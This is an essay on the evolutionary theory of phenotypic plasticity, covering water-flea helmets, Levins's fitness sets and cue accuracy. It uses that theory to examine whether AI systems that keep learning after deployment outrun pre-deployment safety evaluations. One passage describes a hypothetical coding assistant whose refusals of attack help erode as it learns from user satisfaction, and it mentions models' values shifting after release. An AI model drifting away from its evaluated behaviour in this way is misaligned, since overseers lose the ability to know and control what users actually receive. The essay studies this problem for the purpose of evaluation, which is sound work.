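# Phenotypic plasticity in changing environments and the evaluation of AI systems that keep learning after deployment

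## The argument and the concepts it uses

Phenotypic plasticity is the ability of one genotype, the set of genes an organism inherits, to produce different traits in different environments. Evolutionary theory specifies when natural selection favours this ability over fixed traits. A related argument about artificial intelligence is that if a system keeps changing after its release, tests on a fixed copy cannot show how it will behave.

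The water flea *Daphnia cucullata*, a crustacean about a millimetre long, is a textbook case of plasticity. In European lakes it has a long helmet on its head in summer and a short one from autumn to spring. Laforsch and Tollrian (2004), in *Inducible Defenses in Multipredator Environments*, raised animals of a single clone, all with the same genotype, in beakers that each held a mesh cage. Some cages contained predators, such as larvae of the phantom midge *Chaoborus*, and the mesh kept the predators in but let their chemicals through. After three to five weeks, fleas 600 to 800 micrometres long had helmets averaging 30% of body length in the beakers with midge larvae and 14% in the beakers without predators. When midge larvae attacked fleas of this size, they ate those with short helmets in 63% of attacks and those with long helmets in 32%. Among larger fleas the figures were 47% and 7%,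 but the smallest gained no measurable protection from the midges.

Composer is a language model that writes code inside the editor Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company converts users' responses to the model's work into rewards and uses them to adjust all of the model's weights. The company then tests the new version and, if the results are good, releases it, as often as every five hours. An examiner who tests one version of Composer may therefore be testing weights that no one is using a week later, just as an examiner who measured the flea only in clean water would find only a short helmet.

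### Terms from evolutionary biology

An organism's phenotype is the set of traits it actually has, including its body and behaviour. Fitness is reproductive success, in the simplest case the number of surviving offspring. Selection occurs when differences in phenotype cause differences in fitness. Mary Jane West-Eberhard, in her foreword to Pfennig's *Phenotypic Plasticity & Evolution* (2021), stresses that selection acts on phenotypes and does not require genetic differences. Midge larvae would eat more of the short-helmeted fleas than of the long-helmeted ones even if all of them belonged to one clone, but the clone's genes would be the same afterwards. Selection can change a lineage only if some of the variation is heritable.

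*The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022) separates plasticity, which is adjustment within an organism's lifespan, from evolution, which is adaptation across generations. Plasticity includes lasting effects on development, reversible adjustments that take hours or weeks, and learning, which is plasticity of behaviour. The boundary between plasticity and evolution is not perfectly sharp. According to *Predator-Induced Plasticity in Invertebrates* (Oxford University Press), the offspring of a water flea that has grown a long helmet are born with the same head shape even where there is no predator.

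A reaction norm is the rule that says which trait a genotype produces in each environment, a concept that Joschinski and Bonte, in *Trans-generational plasticity and bet-hedging*, trace to Woltereck's work of 1913. In symbols,

z = f_g(e),

where g is the genotype, e the environment and z the resulting trait. For Laforsch and Tollrian's clone, in the size class above, the rule gives a relative helmet length of 14% without predators, 28% with the copepod *Cyclops*, 30% with midge larvae and 34% with the predatory water flea *Leptodora*. A fixed type has a flat reaction norm, so that z is the same whatever e may be. Of course, a reaction norm that is not flat need not be useful. Joschinski and Bonte complain that biologists commonly ignore this, and that they also use "plasticity" for phenotypic variation in general, some of which has other causes. When selection favours plasticity, it favours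 one reaction norm over another: a lineage that grows long helmets only near predators leaves more descendants than lineages that always grow them or never do.

### Terms for AI systems

A neural network uses a large set of numbers, called weights, to turn inputs into outputs, and training adjusts these weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment, and a frozen model is one whose weights do not change while it is in use. Fazl Barez (2026), in a post for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative called *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, writes that developers usually train a large language model, freeze it, evaluate it, and then deploy it. Developers may later use what they have learned from users to train a new version, but they also evaluate that version before releasing it.

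In this argument, continual learning means repeatedly updating a model's weights from new experience after deployment (its release into use). Some authors, including Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, also apply the term to systems that only accumulate information within a conversation, or that write notes to an external store and read them later. The weights of these systems may never change. Barez distinguishes them from systems that update their weights because an operator can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody has a reliable method for removing a harmful pattern from weights.

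Whether Composer counts as a system that keeps learning after deployment depends partly on the definition. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions that a provider releases, and Barez places cycles of retraining, testing and release within the older sequence. But in *Position* (2026), Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi treat Cursor's code-completion model Tab, which the company updates in a similar way, as a successful case of continual reinforcement learning (learning from rewards without a final stopping point). Composer counts by the definition used here, because experience in deployment repeatedly changes its weights. Under that definition, the tests between checkpoints are part of how it learns.

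That is why the term "update rule" has to be broad. It means the whole procedure that turns experience in deployment into new weights, including the selection of data, the reward and any safeguards. If θ_t stands for the weights after t updates and D_t for the experience the system has gathered since the last one, then

θ_{t+1} = U(θ_t, D_t),

where U is the update rule. For a frozen model θ_t is always equal to θ_0, the weights at release. The update rule resembles a reaction norm, in that the rule can stay the same while its products vary with the surroundings. But the weights after a hundred updates depend on everything that went into the earlier ninety-nine, perhaps also on the order in which it came, whereas the simple formula for the flea has only the environment as its input.

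An evaluation is a test of what a system can do or tends to do. It may be a benchmark, which is a fixed set of scored tasks, or red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Pre-deployment evaluation is testing before release to users. Drift is a change in a system's behaviour relative to the version evaluators tested.

### What machine learning calls plasticity

Machine-learning researchers use "plasticity" to mean the capacity to keep learning, which differs from the biological sense. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts through robots and other machines, defines it as the capacity to acquire or revise competence when existing behaviour is inadequate. The survey also cites 2024 work by Dohare and colleagues showing that standard deep-learning methods can gradually lose this capacity. Either property can exist without the other. A water flea that switches between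 two head shapes is plastic in the biologist's sense even if it never acquires a third. A network may have a large capacity to keep learning but acquire nothing further once its developer has frozen it.

In *Dimensionless Controls of Plasticity Under Alternating Tasks*, Skriloff (2026) notes the double meaning of "plasticity" and tries to extend a biological result to neural networks. García-Galindo and Ahnert had reported that plasticity evolves in RNA molecules when environments alternate, and that four factors control it: the difference between the two targets, the time between switches, the mutation rate and the size of the neutral set (the genotypes that produce the same phenotype). Skriloff trained small networks alternately on two sets of yes-or-no answers to the same 128 inputs. The share of answers on which the two sets disagreed accounted for 94% of the variation in how close a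 network came to mastering both. The learning rate, which stands in for the mutation rate, and the time between switches mainly affected how much a network forgot at each switch. Neutral set size, here the share of possible weight settings that yield the same answers, accounted for about 0.01%.

So one of the four biological factors had almost no effect in this setting. The set-up also differs from the flea's situation in that the inputs did not indicate which set of answers was currently correct, so a network could follow a switch only by changing its weights. The flea has a chemical cue and responds by growing a helmet that its genotype already provides for.

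### The four premises

The argument about AI joins claims that different authors have made for different purposes. Set out in full, it runs as follows:

1. Fluctuating environments favour plastic types over fixed ones.
2. Deployment fluctuates in that way, and developers' choices act like selection, so deployed systems will come to update their weights.
3. After such updates, nobody can rely any longer on findings from a frozen checkpoint.
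4. Nothing that anyone does before deployment can fill the gap.

Therefore, systems that keep learning need evaluations of their own in place of pre-deployment ones.

Premise 1 has a long history in biology. Desmond, in *Adapting to Environmental Heterogeneity*, lists thirteen traits and properties, from homeostasis to sex and cognition, that biologists have explained as adaptations to variable environments, and plasticity is among them. Desmond also reports the biologist Massimo Pigliucci's warning that plasticity cannot be an adaptation to variability as such, only to certain patterns of it in space and time. One relevant feature of a pattern is its grain, meaning how long or how large the patches of environment are relative to an organism's life. "Fluctuating environments" in premise 1 is therefore shorthand for environments with a suitable pattern. Because premise 2 includes the words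 "in that way", it holds only if the world changes after a system's release in a manner that would favour plasticity.

Behdin and colleagues distinguish four sources of change. A system's own actions alter its surroundings, as when a recommender changes its users' tastes. Conditions also shift for outside reasons such as seasons or ageing hardware, the people in charge revise their goals, and situations arise that training never covered. From this they conclude that deployed agents should never stop learning, provided that a reward signal is still available and the world is too complex for the agent to master with its resources. They exempt a checkers engine that has provably solved its game. Their conclusion is about what developers ought to do, however, whereas premise 2 is a prediction.

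The appeal to selection is meant to close that distance. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies to AI the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and the variants spread at different rates. Developers build systems with different features, and competition determines which features become more common. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights in training, to the development of a single organism. It compares the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to the forces that determine which organisms survive and reproduce. In these terms, a frozen model is the fixed type, a model with an update rule that runs after release is the plastic type, and premise 2 is the claim that the market will come to favour the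 plastic type.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry go further in *Evolvable AI* and consider systems whose learning rules themselves evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Premise 2 as worded describes a breeder scenario, since the developers do the selecting. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction useful but doubt that regulators can apply it until someone translates it into measurable thresholds.

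Premise 3 moves from evolution to testing, and Barez states it most fully. A government institute receives a model M, tests it and writes a report, and the developer then deploys M. The report describes what users get if the model is frozen, but a model that keeps learning becomes M′, then M″, and so on, and the report describes none of these later versions. Barez's example is an imaginary coding assistant that refuses to help with attacks on software. Users who object to a refusal often turn out to have legitimate reasons, and a model that learns from their satisfaction may come to refuse less, even if no one attacks it. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) treats the same problem as the main drawback of continual learning in deployment, ahead of computing time, because benchmark reports, red-team reviews and outside approvals all refer to one specific set of weights. A forum post, *How might continual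 learning affect safety and alignment?*, suggests that a model's goals and values could change after release, and points out that current safety measures would no longer be the last step in shaping the model.

Premise 4 is easy to overlook, but the conclusion does not follow without it. Even if findings from a checkpoint expire, evaluators could still test the update rule before release by giving the system simulated experience, letting it learn and examining it at intervals. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose this. Anyone who wants to replace pre-deployment evaluation has to hold that such tests also fail, along with every other precaution available before release.

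The argument uses biology only in premises 1 and 2, which are meant to show that systems that update their own weights are coming. If a company already runs such a system, the question of how to test it arises regardless of evolutionary theory. Even a good evolutionary case for continual learning would not show how long a test result stays valid.

### A strong conclusion and a weak one

The words "in place of" make the conclusion strong. A weaker conclusion would be that systems that keep learning need their own evaluations in addition to pre-deployment ones. Premise 3 is enough to support this for any system that does update its weights. The strong conclusion also requires premise 4. Arguably, it further requires the assumption that checkpoint tests aren't worth the effort, since they still provide information about the system at release, before its first update.

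The difference matters in practice because a rule built on the strong conclusion would let a developer release a system without testing it first. The proposals by Barez and by Pacchiardi and colleagues both fit the weak conclusion. Barez concludes that pre-deployment evaluation becomes "insufficient", although the claim that continual learning "invalidates our primary tools for ensuring AI systems behave as intended" can sound close to the strong conclusion. One of Barez's proposed remedies is to require that a deployed model stay within some measurable distance of its evaluated state, which nobody could measure without evaluating the model first. Pacchiardi and colleagues call current practice structurally inadequate for systems that keep learning, and propose combining simulated experience before release with monitors that forecast the system's behaviour afterwards.

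## Fine-grained and coarse-grained environments

The population biologist Richard Levins developed the classical theory of evolution in varying environments in papers from 1962 on and in his book *Evolution in Changing Environments* (1968). *A strategy to what end?* (2024), a history of Levins's programme, describes it as partly an attempt to establish which kinds of environmental change lead to which kinds of plasticity, so it is a good place to look for the conditions that premise 1 leaves out. Most of the theory, though, compares organisms whose traits are fixed. According to *The problem of mediocre generalists* (Visher and Boots, 2020), its basic question was why every species isn't a flexible generalist, given that environments vary almost everywhere. Levins assumed that adapting to one environment reduces fitness in another, and showed that the pattern of variation affects whether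 the adaptation is still worthwhile.

### Grain

An environment is fine-grained for an organism that passes through many different patches in its life, and coarse-grained for one that spends its life in a single patch. The patches may lie side by side or follow one another in time. A wood whose trees have two colours of bark is fine-grained for a moth that lands on many of them. The same wood is coarse-grained for a plant that germinates in either good or poor soil and stays there.

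Millstein (2014), in *How the Concept of 'Population' Resolves Concepts of 'Environment'*, adds Levins's third category, the homogeneous environment, which is uniform throughout an organism's life. The philosopher Robert Brandon would count the moth's wood as homogeneous too, since every moth meets the same average background. Millstein prefers to keep the categories separate because they lead to different predictions. For example, plasticity is more likely to evolve in a fine-grained environment than in a homogeneous one. In intermediate cases, an organism visits a few patches, but not enough to experience the average.

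### The fitness set and the adaptive function

When there are two environments, each phenotype can be plotted as a point on a graph whose axes are fitness in environment 1 (W1) and fitness in environment 2 (W2). The fitness set consists of the points for all the phenotypes the organism could have. Along its outer edge, which runs from the best phenotype for one environment to the best for the other, any gain in W1 brings a loss in W2.

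The shape of this edge depends on how different the environments are. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) describes a model in which each phenotype has one environment that suits it best, and its fitness declines as conditions move away from it. If the two environments are similar relative to this tolerance, an intermediate phenotype does well in both, so the edge curves outward and the set is convex. If they are very different, the intermediate phenotype does badly in both, so the edge curves inward and the set is concave. For bell-shaped fitness curves with standard deviation σ, the edge begins to curve inward once the two environments are more than 2σ apart. Later authors often call the trade-off weak when the set is convex and strong when it is concave.

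The fitness set shows what is possible but not what is best. For that Levins used an adaptive function, which combines W1 and W2 into one measure of how fast a population grows. If p is the proportion of environment 1, the function for a fine-grained environment is

pW1 + (1 − p)W2,

and for an environment that is coarse-grained in time it is

W1^p · W2^(1−p).

The linear form is an arithmetic mean. It applies because each individual meets both environments in the proportions p and 1 − p, and its gains from successive patches add up. The product form is a geometric mean, and it applies because populations grow multiplicatively.

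### Why growth over generations multiplies

Imagine a population of N_0 identical organisms that reproduce once and die. If each leaves on average λ_0 surviving offspring, the next generation has N_0 · λ_0 members. These are now the parents, so if each of them leaves λ_1 offspring there will be N_0 · λ_0 · λ_1 in the generation after that. Autzen and Okasha (2022), in *On geometric mean fitness*, give the general formula, which assumes that crowding does not slow growth:

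N_t = N_0 · λ_0 · λ_1 · … · λ_{t−1}.

Now let each whole generation meet a single environment, which is environment 1 with probability p, independently of earlier generations. Over a long period, a share of the factors close to p will equal W1 and the rest will equal W2. The population after t generations is then roughly

N_0 · W1^(pt) · W2^((1−p)t) = N_0 · (W1^p · W2^(1−p))^t.

In the long run, the lineage therefore grows as if its growth factor in every generation were its geometric mean fitness, W1^p · W2^(1−p). The logarithm of this fitness, p ln W1 + (1 − p) ln W2, is the long-run growth rate per generation, so a type that maximises one also maximises the other.

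Growth also multiplies over generations in a fine-grained environment, but every generation grows by the same factor, pW1 + (1 − p)W2, so the geometric and arithmetic means are equal. When the factor varies between generations, the geometric mean is always lower than the arithmetic mean. In the extreme case, a single generation with a fitness of zero ends the lineage, however well earlier generations did.

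### A specialist against a generalist

Let the two environments be equally likely. A specialist has a fitness of 2.0 in its own environment and 0.4 in the other, while a generalist has 1.1 in both.

| Type | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist on environment 1 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.89 |
| Generalist | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If each individual meets both environments many times, specialists multiply by 1.2 per generation and generalists by 1.1. From 1,000 founders, and with no limit on population size, there would be about 38,000 specialists after twenty generations but only 6,700 generalists. If each generation meets only one environment, and ten of the twenty meet environment 1, there would still be 6,700 generalists but only 107 specialists. The order of good and bad generations makes no difference, because it does not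 change the product of their growth rates.

If each generation's environment is random and independent of the others, the specialists have about a 13% chance of being ahead after twenty generations and about a 0.6% chance after a hundred. The expected number of specialists after twenty generations is still 38,000, the same as under fine grain. Most of that average comes from a few improbable sequences with many good generations, while in a typical sequence the specialists decline.

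When whole generations share an environment, the generalist beats both specialists if environment 1 occurs between 37% and 63% of the time. Outside that range, the specialist for the more common environment does better. In fine-grained environments, the generalist never does best, because one of the two specialists always averages at least 1.2.

### How the shape of the set decides

A lineage could also be half specialists on environment 1 and half specialists on environment 2. Its members would average (2.0 + 0.4)/2 = 1.2 in either environment, so the lineage would grow by a factor of 1.2 in every generation and outgrow the generalist. On the graph, mixtures of two types lie on the straight line between them. This mixture is at (1.2, 1.2), and the generalist, at (1.1, 1.1), lies below the line, so the set is concave. If the generalist had a fitness of 1.3 in both environments, it would lie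 above the line, the set would be convex, and the generalist would beat both the specialists and their mixture under either adaptive function.

Levins's graphical method generalises this. One draws the contours of the adaptive function, which join points of equal growth, and finds the highest contour that touches the set or the straight lines that mixtures add to it. The linear form has straight contours, and the highest one that touches the line between two specialists either touches it at one end or coincides with it, so a mixture can never do better than the better specialist. The product form has curved contours, and the highest one may touch the line between its ends. If neither environment is too rare, the outcomes are as follows.

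| Fitness set | Linear form | Product form |
|---|---|---|
| Convex (weak trade-off) | One intermediate type | One intermediate type |
| Concave (strong trade-off) | Specialist on the more common environment | Mixture of types |

In the worked example, an environment is "too rare" to justify keeping any specialists for it when it occurs in less than one generation in six. The table leaves out an organism that could detect its environment and develop into the right specialist. If detection were infallible and did not reduce fitness, that organism would be at (2.0, 2.0), far outside the set of fixed types.

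Levins knew that such models are artificial, and tested the main result by deriving it in different ways. A second model drops the assumption about the shape of the fitness curve and fixes only the total fitness that a population can distribute over many environments. Under fine grain, the best population puts all of its fitness into the most common environment, but when environments vary over time, it divides fitness in proportion to how often each one occurs. A third model adds simple genetics, with one gene in two variants. All three models support the conclusion that uncertain environments lead to broad niches, while environments that are diverse but certain lead to specialisation. Levins, who wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," regarded this agreement as evidence that the conclusion did not depend on the simplifications of any one model.

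### Individual-level and population-level variation

Conditions can also vary within a generation, when individuals live in different places. Suppose that the specialist's offspring scatter at random and that each spends its life in one patch. The environment is coarse-grained, since half of the offspring have a fitness of 2.0 and the other half 0.4. In a large population these differences average out, and the lineage grows by a factor of 1.2 in every generation, just as it does under fine grain, so the specialist wins again. The product form applies only when the members of a lineage experience good and bad conditions together; uncertainty for each individual isn't enough.

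Levins's treatment is not entirely clear on this. In his 1962 paper, he did not distinguish fine from coarse grain and used the linear form for all variation in space. In his 1966 essay, he restricted the linear form to fine grain and used the product form for coarse grain, reasoning that each individual there lives in one environment or the other. The product form would give the wrong answer for offspring that scatter independently and don't compete for places. The vocabulary has since become more confusing, because some writers call variation in space fine-grained whenever relatives meet different conditions, even if each stays in one patch.

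*Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty* (Donaldson-Matasci, Lachmann and Bergstrom, 2008) replaces "spatial" and "temporal", which some authors use for the two kinds of variation, with the more general labels "individual-level" and "population-level". Population-level variation affects all individuals at once on the time scale of a generation, as years of drought do. Individual-level variation affects members of the same generation differently. The arithmetic mean applies to individual-level variation and the geometric mean to population-level variation. The new labels are better because knowing whether conditions differ in space or in time is not enough to tell which mean applies. For example, ponds that dry up on different dates differ in time, but if each frog has its own pond, the risk is individual.

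Many real cases combine the two levels. Suppose that in half of all generations 75% of the specialist's offspring land in environment 1, and in the other half only 25% do. The lineage's growth factors are 1.6 and 0.8, and their geometric mean is 1.13, slightly above the generalist's 1.1. With a split of 80% and 20%, the two types do almost exactly equally well, and with more extreme splits the generalist does better.

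Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues model a more realistic case, frogs that breed in temporary ponds. A tadpole that waits longer to become a frog grows larger and has higher fitness, but it dies if the pond dries up first. Tadpoles cannot leave the water before day 16. Ponds last an average of 36 days in dry years (standard deviation 3 days) and 56 days in wet years (standard deviation 6 days). The type of year is population-level variation, and the spread among ponds within a year is individual-level variation.

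The resulting fitness set is partly convex and partly concave. Up to day 32, waiting raises fitness in both kinds of year, so there is no trade-off. From day 32 to day 34 the trade-off is weak and a single type is best. Between days 34 and 48 it is strong, and a mixture of tadpoles, some leaving on day 34 and others on day 48, multiplies faster than any single type in between. That mixture is the best strategy if fewer than 38% of years are dry, but a single early type does better if dry years are more frequent.

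When the modellers doubled the spread of drying times among ponds within each year, the concave part of the fitness set disappeared. Drying times in wet and dry years then overlapped so much that the difference between years mattered less, and a single generalist was best at any frequency of dry years. Individual-level variation can thus change the shape of the fitness set as well as how one averages over it.

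A similar qualification applies to variation within a life, because its fitness effects don't always add up. *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* (Haaland, Wright and colleagues, 2018) contrasts fitness effects that add up within a lifetime with effects across generations, which multiply. Food from different patches adds up. But a small bird must survive every one of a series of cold nights to breed, so its chances of surviving each night multiply within a single life. The linear form is wrong for a trait that affects survival on those nights, even though the environment is fine-grained.

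### Later criticisms

Levins compared whole populations and concluded that a mixed population can be the best one when the environment varies in time. One criticism is that if the types differ genetically, selection also acts within the population, so each run of environment 1 makes specialists on environment 1 more common, whether or not the population as a whole benefits. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues point out that natural selection does not in general maximise the geometric mean fitness of such a population. The fitness-set method works better when a single genotype produces all the types, because the mixture then belongs to one lineage that competes with others.

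The method is also limited because it gives every phenotype a fixed fitness. Rueffler, Van Dooren and Metz (2004), in *Adaptive Walks on Changing Landscapes*, observe that Levins explicitly left out selection that depends on population density or on how common the competing types are. They replace fixed fitness with invasion fitness, the long-term growth rate of a rare mutant in a population of residents.

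In the worked example, suppose that half of the patches are of each kind, offspring scatter at random, and each patch supports a fixed number of adults, so that an organism's success depends on how it compares with its neighbours. In a population of generalists, a rare specialist grows at first by a factor of (2.0/1.1 + 0.4/1.1)/2 = 1.09 per generation, so it can invade. A rare generalist can also invade a population of specialists on environment 1, where its factor is (1.1/2.0 + 1.1/0.4)/2 = 1.65. Once the two kinds of specialist are equally common, though, a rare generalist has a factor of only 1.1/1.2 = 0.92 and dies out. Individual-level variation, which favoured a single specialist when growth was unlimited, therefore maintains both kinds when each patch supports a fixed number of adults.

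The trade-offs are also less certain than the theory suggests. The curvature of a trade-off decides the outcome, but Rueffler and colleagues knew of no study that had measured it in detail for any life-history trade-off (one between traits such as survival and reproduction) in a particular organism. Visher and Boots review work on viruses and other organisms in which experimenters often failed to find the trade-offs they looked for. For viruses, the correlation between fitness on one host and fitness on another can be negative, zero or positive.

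This evidence against Levins is not conclusive, since rich laboratory conditions can hide costs. Poorly adapted organisms may also improve in several environments at once and face a trade-off only when they reach the limit of what is possible. But generalists may do worse even without a trade-off. If each generation meets only one of two environments, selection acts less often on genes that matter in the other, and harmful mutations accumulate in those genes. A generalist that at first matched every specialist could fall behind in this way.

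Autzen and Okasha mention two limits of geometric mean fitness. It predicts the eventual winner in a very large population, but in a small one the probability that a rare variant will take over can be a better guide. It is also of little use for predicting the short run, because the type with the higher long-run growth rate may remain rare for a long time. They argue that no measure of fitness is correct for every model and every question.

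The geometric mean does not always predict which mutation will take over, even in a large population over a long period. In *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments*, McEnany and Good (2026) modelled large asexual populations in which many beneficial mutations compete while the environment alternates between two states. In their simulations, a mutation that helped much more in one state than in the other was sometimes 10 to 100 times as likely to take over as a mutation with the same geometric mean fitness and equal effects in both. It could take over even with a lower geometric mean.

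This happens because a lineage that expands early, while conditions suit it, has more members in which further beneficial mutations can arise. Members that gain these mutations keep their advantage after the environment changes, and it compounds as they produce more mutations. The effect disappears when the environment switches too fast for the trade-off to matter in either state. The result is theoretical, and its conditions are most likely to be met in microbes and other single-celled organisms.

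Millstein's more basic objection is that Levins gives no rule for where an environment ends. In the 1950s biologists disagreed about this in studies of the grove snail *Cepaea nemoralis*, whose shells may be pink, brown or yellow. Thrushes catch the snails that stand out against their background. Arthur Cain and Philip Sheppard, working in England, avoided places with mixed vegetation because they expected the effects of selection in different parts of a colony to cancel out. Maxime Lamotte, working in France, included such places. Millstein imagines a region with seven patches of three kinds. Depending on where one draws the boundaries, it contains seven homogeneous environments, one coarse-grained environment, or three mixed environments, two of them fine-grained.

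The choice affects the theory's predictions, including those about plasticity. Millstein lists adaptive plasticity as an expected result of fine grain, whereas coarse grain would be expected to produce adaptation to the local patch and no particular pattern of plasticity. The proposed solution is to treat the environment as extending as far as the population does. How often individuals move between patches then determines whether the environment is fine-grained or coarse-grained.

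## When plasticity beats a fixed trait

An organism that always detected its environment correctly, and lost no fitness by being able to respond to it, would do better than all of Levins's fixed types. Real organisms make mistakes, and the ability to respond may lower their fitness even when they make none. Premise 1 therefore depends on how often a plastic organism can be wrong before a fixed trait does better.

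### Cues and agents of selection

On the rocky shores of the northern Gulf of California, one species of barnacle grows in two shapes, a volcano-shaped cone and a bent form, which Lively recalls in *Contrasting the Ecological Hypotheses* first taking for different species. Chemicals from a predatory snail, *Acanthina angelica*, induce the bent form, which resists the snail's attacks better but grows more slowly and has fewer offspring. The snails hide in crevices at high tide and come out to feed as the water falls, so barnacles near a crevice are in danger, while those about 20 centimetres away are fairly safe.

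*Canalization Versus Developmental Conversion in a Spatially Variable Environment* (Lively, 1986) models this situation. Young barnacles settle at random in a dangerous patch or a safe one and follow one of three strategies: always grow the defended form, never grow it, or grow it only when the cue is present. Each strategy is evolutionarily stable under some combination of cue accuracy and patch frequency, meaning that no rare alternative can invade. The third, plastic strategy is stable when the cue is reliable and neither kind of patch is rare. A lasting mixture of the two fixed types requires fairly narrow conditions.

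The biologist Nancy Moran (1992), in *The Evolutionary Maintenance of Alternative Phenotypes*, treated the problem more generally and included variation over time. She studied polyphenism, in which one genotype can develop into two or more distinct forms. She distinguished the cue, which triggers the development of a form, from the agent of selection, which determines how well that form does. For the barnacle, the two are closely linked because the snail that releases the chemical also eats the barnacles. The link is usually weaker, as in the examples Nijhout (2003) gives in *Development and evolution of adaptive polyphenisms*.

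| Trait | Cue | Agent of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal forms of insects | Day length, harmless temperatures | Lethal temperatures, scarce food |
| Forms of migratory locusts | Crowding | Quantity and quality of food |
| Forms of some caterpillars | Quality of food | Predators |
| Horn length in male beetles | Quantity and quality of food | Mating success |

Short days are useful to an insect as a cue only because cold weather tends to follow them; the short days themselves are harmless. Cue accuracy is the probability that a cue correctly indicates the environment that will later affect the organism. It depends on how the cue relates to that environment and on how the organism senses the cue, so it can fall even if the organism does not change.

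### How accurate the cue has to be

Moran names the quantities that matter when environments differ only in space: the fitness of each phenotype in each environment, the frequency of the environments, any cost of being able to switch, and how well organisms match phenotype to environment. A simple case shows how they combine. Let M be the fitness of an organism whose phenotype matches its environment, m the fitness of one whose phenotype does not, and c the cost of plasticity. The more common environment has frequency p, and the cue has accuracy a in both environments. Offspring scatter at random, so the arithmetic mean applies. The better of the two specialists has an average fitness of

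pM + (1 − p)m,

and the plastic type has

aM + (1 − a)m − c.

Subtracting one from the other gives (a − p)(M − m) − c, so the plastic type wins when

a > p + c/(M − m).

With the specialist's payoffs from the worked example, M = 2.0 and m = 0.4, and a cost of 0.1, the last term is 0.06. The cue must then be right more than 56% of the time if the environments are equally common, and more than 86% of the time if one of them makes up 80% of patches. (The generalist of the example, with 1.1 everywhere, does worse than the specialists here and can be ignored.)

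The threshold rises with p because a fixed type is right whenever the common environment occurs, without needing a cue. Suppose p is 0.8 and the cue is right 75% of the time. Among organisms whose cue indicates the rare environment, 57% are actually in the common one, so they would do better to ignore the cue even though it carries information. Above p = 0.94, no cue is accurate enough to make up for the fitness lost by being plastic.

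The formula assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally serious, which is unlikely for prey. Let G1 be what an organism gains from having the right phenotype in the common environment, and G2 what it gains in the rare one. The plastic type then beats the specialist on the common environment when

a > (pG1 + c) / (pG1 + (1 − p)G2).

Suppose 80% of patches are safe, an unnecessary defence lowers fitness from 2.0 to 1.6, and a missing one lowers it from 2.0 to 0.4. The threshold then falls from 0.86 to 0.66. A type that always grows the defence does as well as one that never does, so the threshold is the same against both. A rare danger can therefore favour plasticity even with a mediocre cue, provided the danger is serious enough to matter but not so serious that permanent defence is better.

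### Errors that a whole generation shares

In the next case, the environment varies over time, and each generation meets only one of two equally common environments. Plasticity must now beat the generalist, because specialist populations shrink in the long run. The cue accuracy this requires depends on whether members of a generation make their mistakes separately or together, which did not matter before.

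If they err independently, a share a of every generation has the right phenotype. The lineage grows by aM + (1 − a)m − c, or 0.3 + 1.6a, in every generation, and exceeds the generalist's 1.1 when a is above 0.50. If a misleading cue reaches everyone, the whole generation is right with probability a and wrong with probability 1 − a. Growth factors of 1.9 and 0.3 then alternate at random, and the geometric mean decides:

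1.9^a · 0.3^(1−a) > 1.1.

Taking logarithms gives a threshold of about 0.70.

The same cue can therefore make plasticity better than a fixed trait when errors are independent and much worse when they are shared. With an accuracy of 0.6 and independent errors, 1,000 plastic founders would have about 10,000 descendants after ten generations, compared with 2,600 for the generalist. With shared errors, they would have 381 after six right generations and four wrong ones. A wrong generation leaves the plastic lineage with 27% of the descendants it would have had as a generalist, while a right one gives it only 73% more, so it takes about 2.4 right generations to make up for one wrong one. When errors are independent, the members that are right keep the lineage going in each generation.

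This helps to explain Moran's finding that variation in time maintains polyphenism more readily than variation in space, sometimes even without a useful cue. At an accuracy of 0.50, the cue in the example carries no information. But because individuals err independently, half of each generation still develops the right form, which is enough for the plastic type to match the generalist despite the fitness penalty for plasticity. The benefit comes from random diversification, which an organism could also achieve without sensing its environment. Against a lineage that produced both forms at random without that penalty, the plastic type would again need an accuracy of 0.56.

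Most cues can mislead either single individuals or a whole generation. Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2013), in *When Unreliable Cues Are Good Enough*, give the example of butterflies that develop darker wings, which keep them warm, if they pupate in cooler parts of the year. Some use day length as the cue. Because day length is the same for every pupa, it misleads the entire generation when a summer is unseasonably cool. Others use the temperature around the pupa, which can mislead one individual in an unusually sunny spot, or everyone if the weather changes before the adults emerge.

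Their model separates the two. The environment e is linked to a global predictor q, such as the general weather during the pupal stage, and each individual receives its own cue c, which reflects q imperfectly. (The letter c stands for the cue in this formula only.) A developmental strategy g gives the probability of each phenotype x for each cue, and f(x, e) is fitness. The long-run growth rate is

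Σ Pr(e) Pr(q|e) log [ Σ Pr(c|q) g(x|c) f(x, e) ],

where the outer sum runs over e and q and the inner one over c and x. Individual errors are inside the logarithm, where they average out within a generation. Shared errors are outside it, where a bad generation counts at its full logarithmic weight.

A lineage can even grow faster when some of its members misread a cue. Suppose the global predictor in the worked example is right in 80% of generations. If every individual reads it perfectly, the lineage grows by a factor of 1.31 per generation. If 10% of individuals misread it, accuracy falls to 74% but the growth factor rises to 1.33, because the misreaders are right when the others are wrong. We therefore can't predict from accuracy alone whether plasticity will beat a fixed trait.

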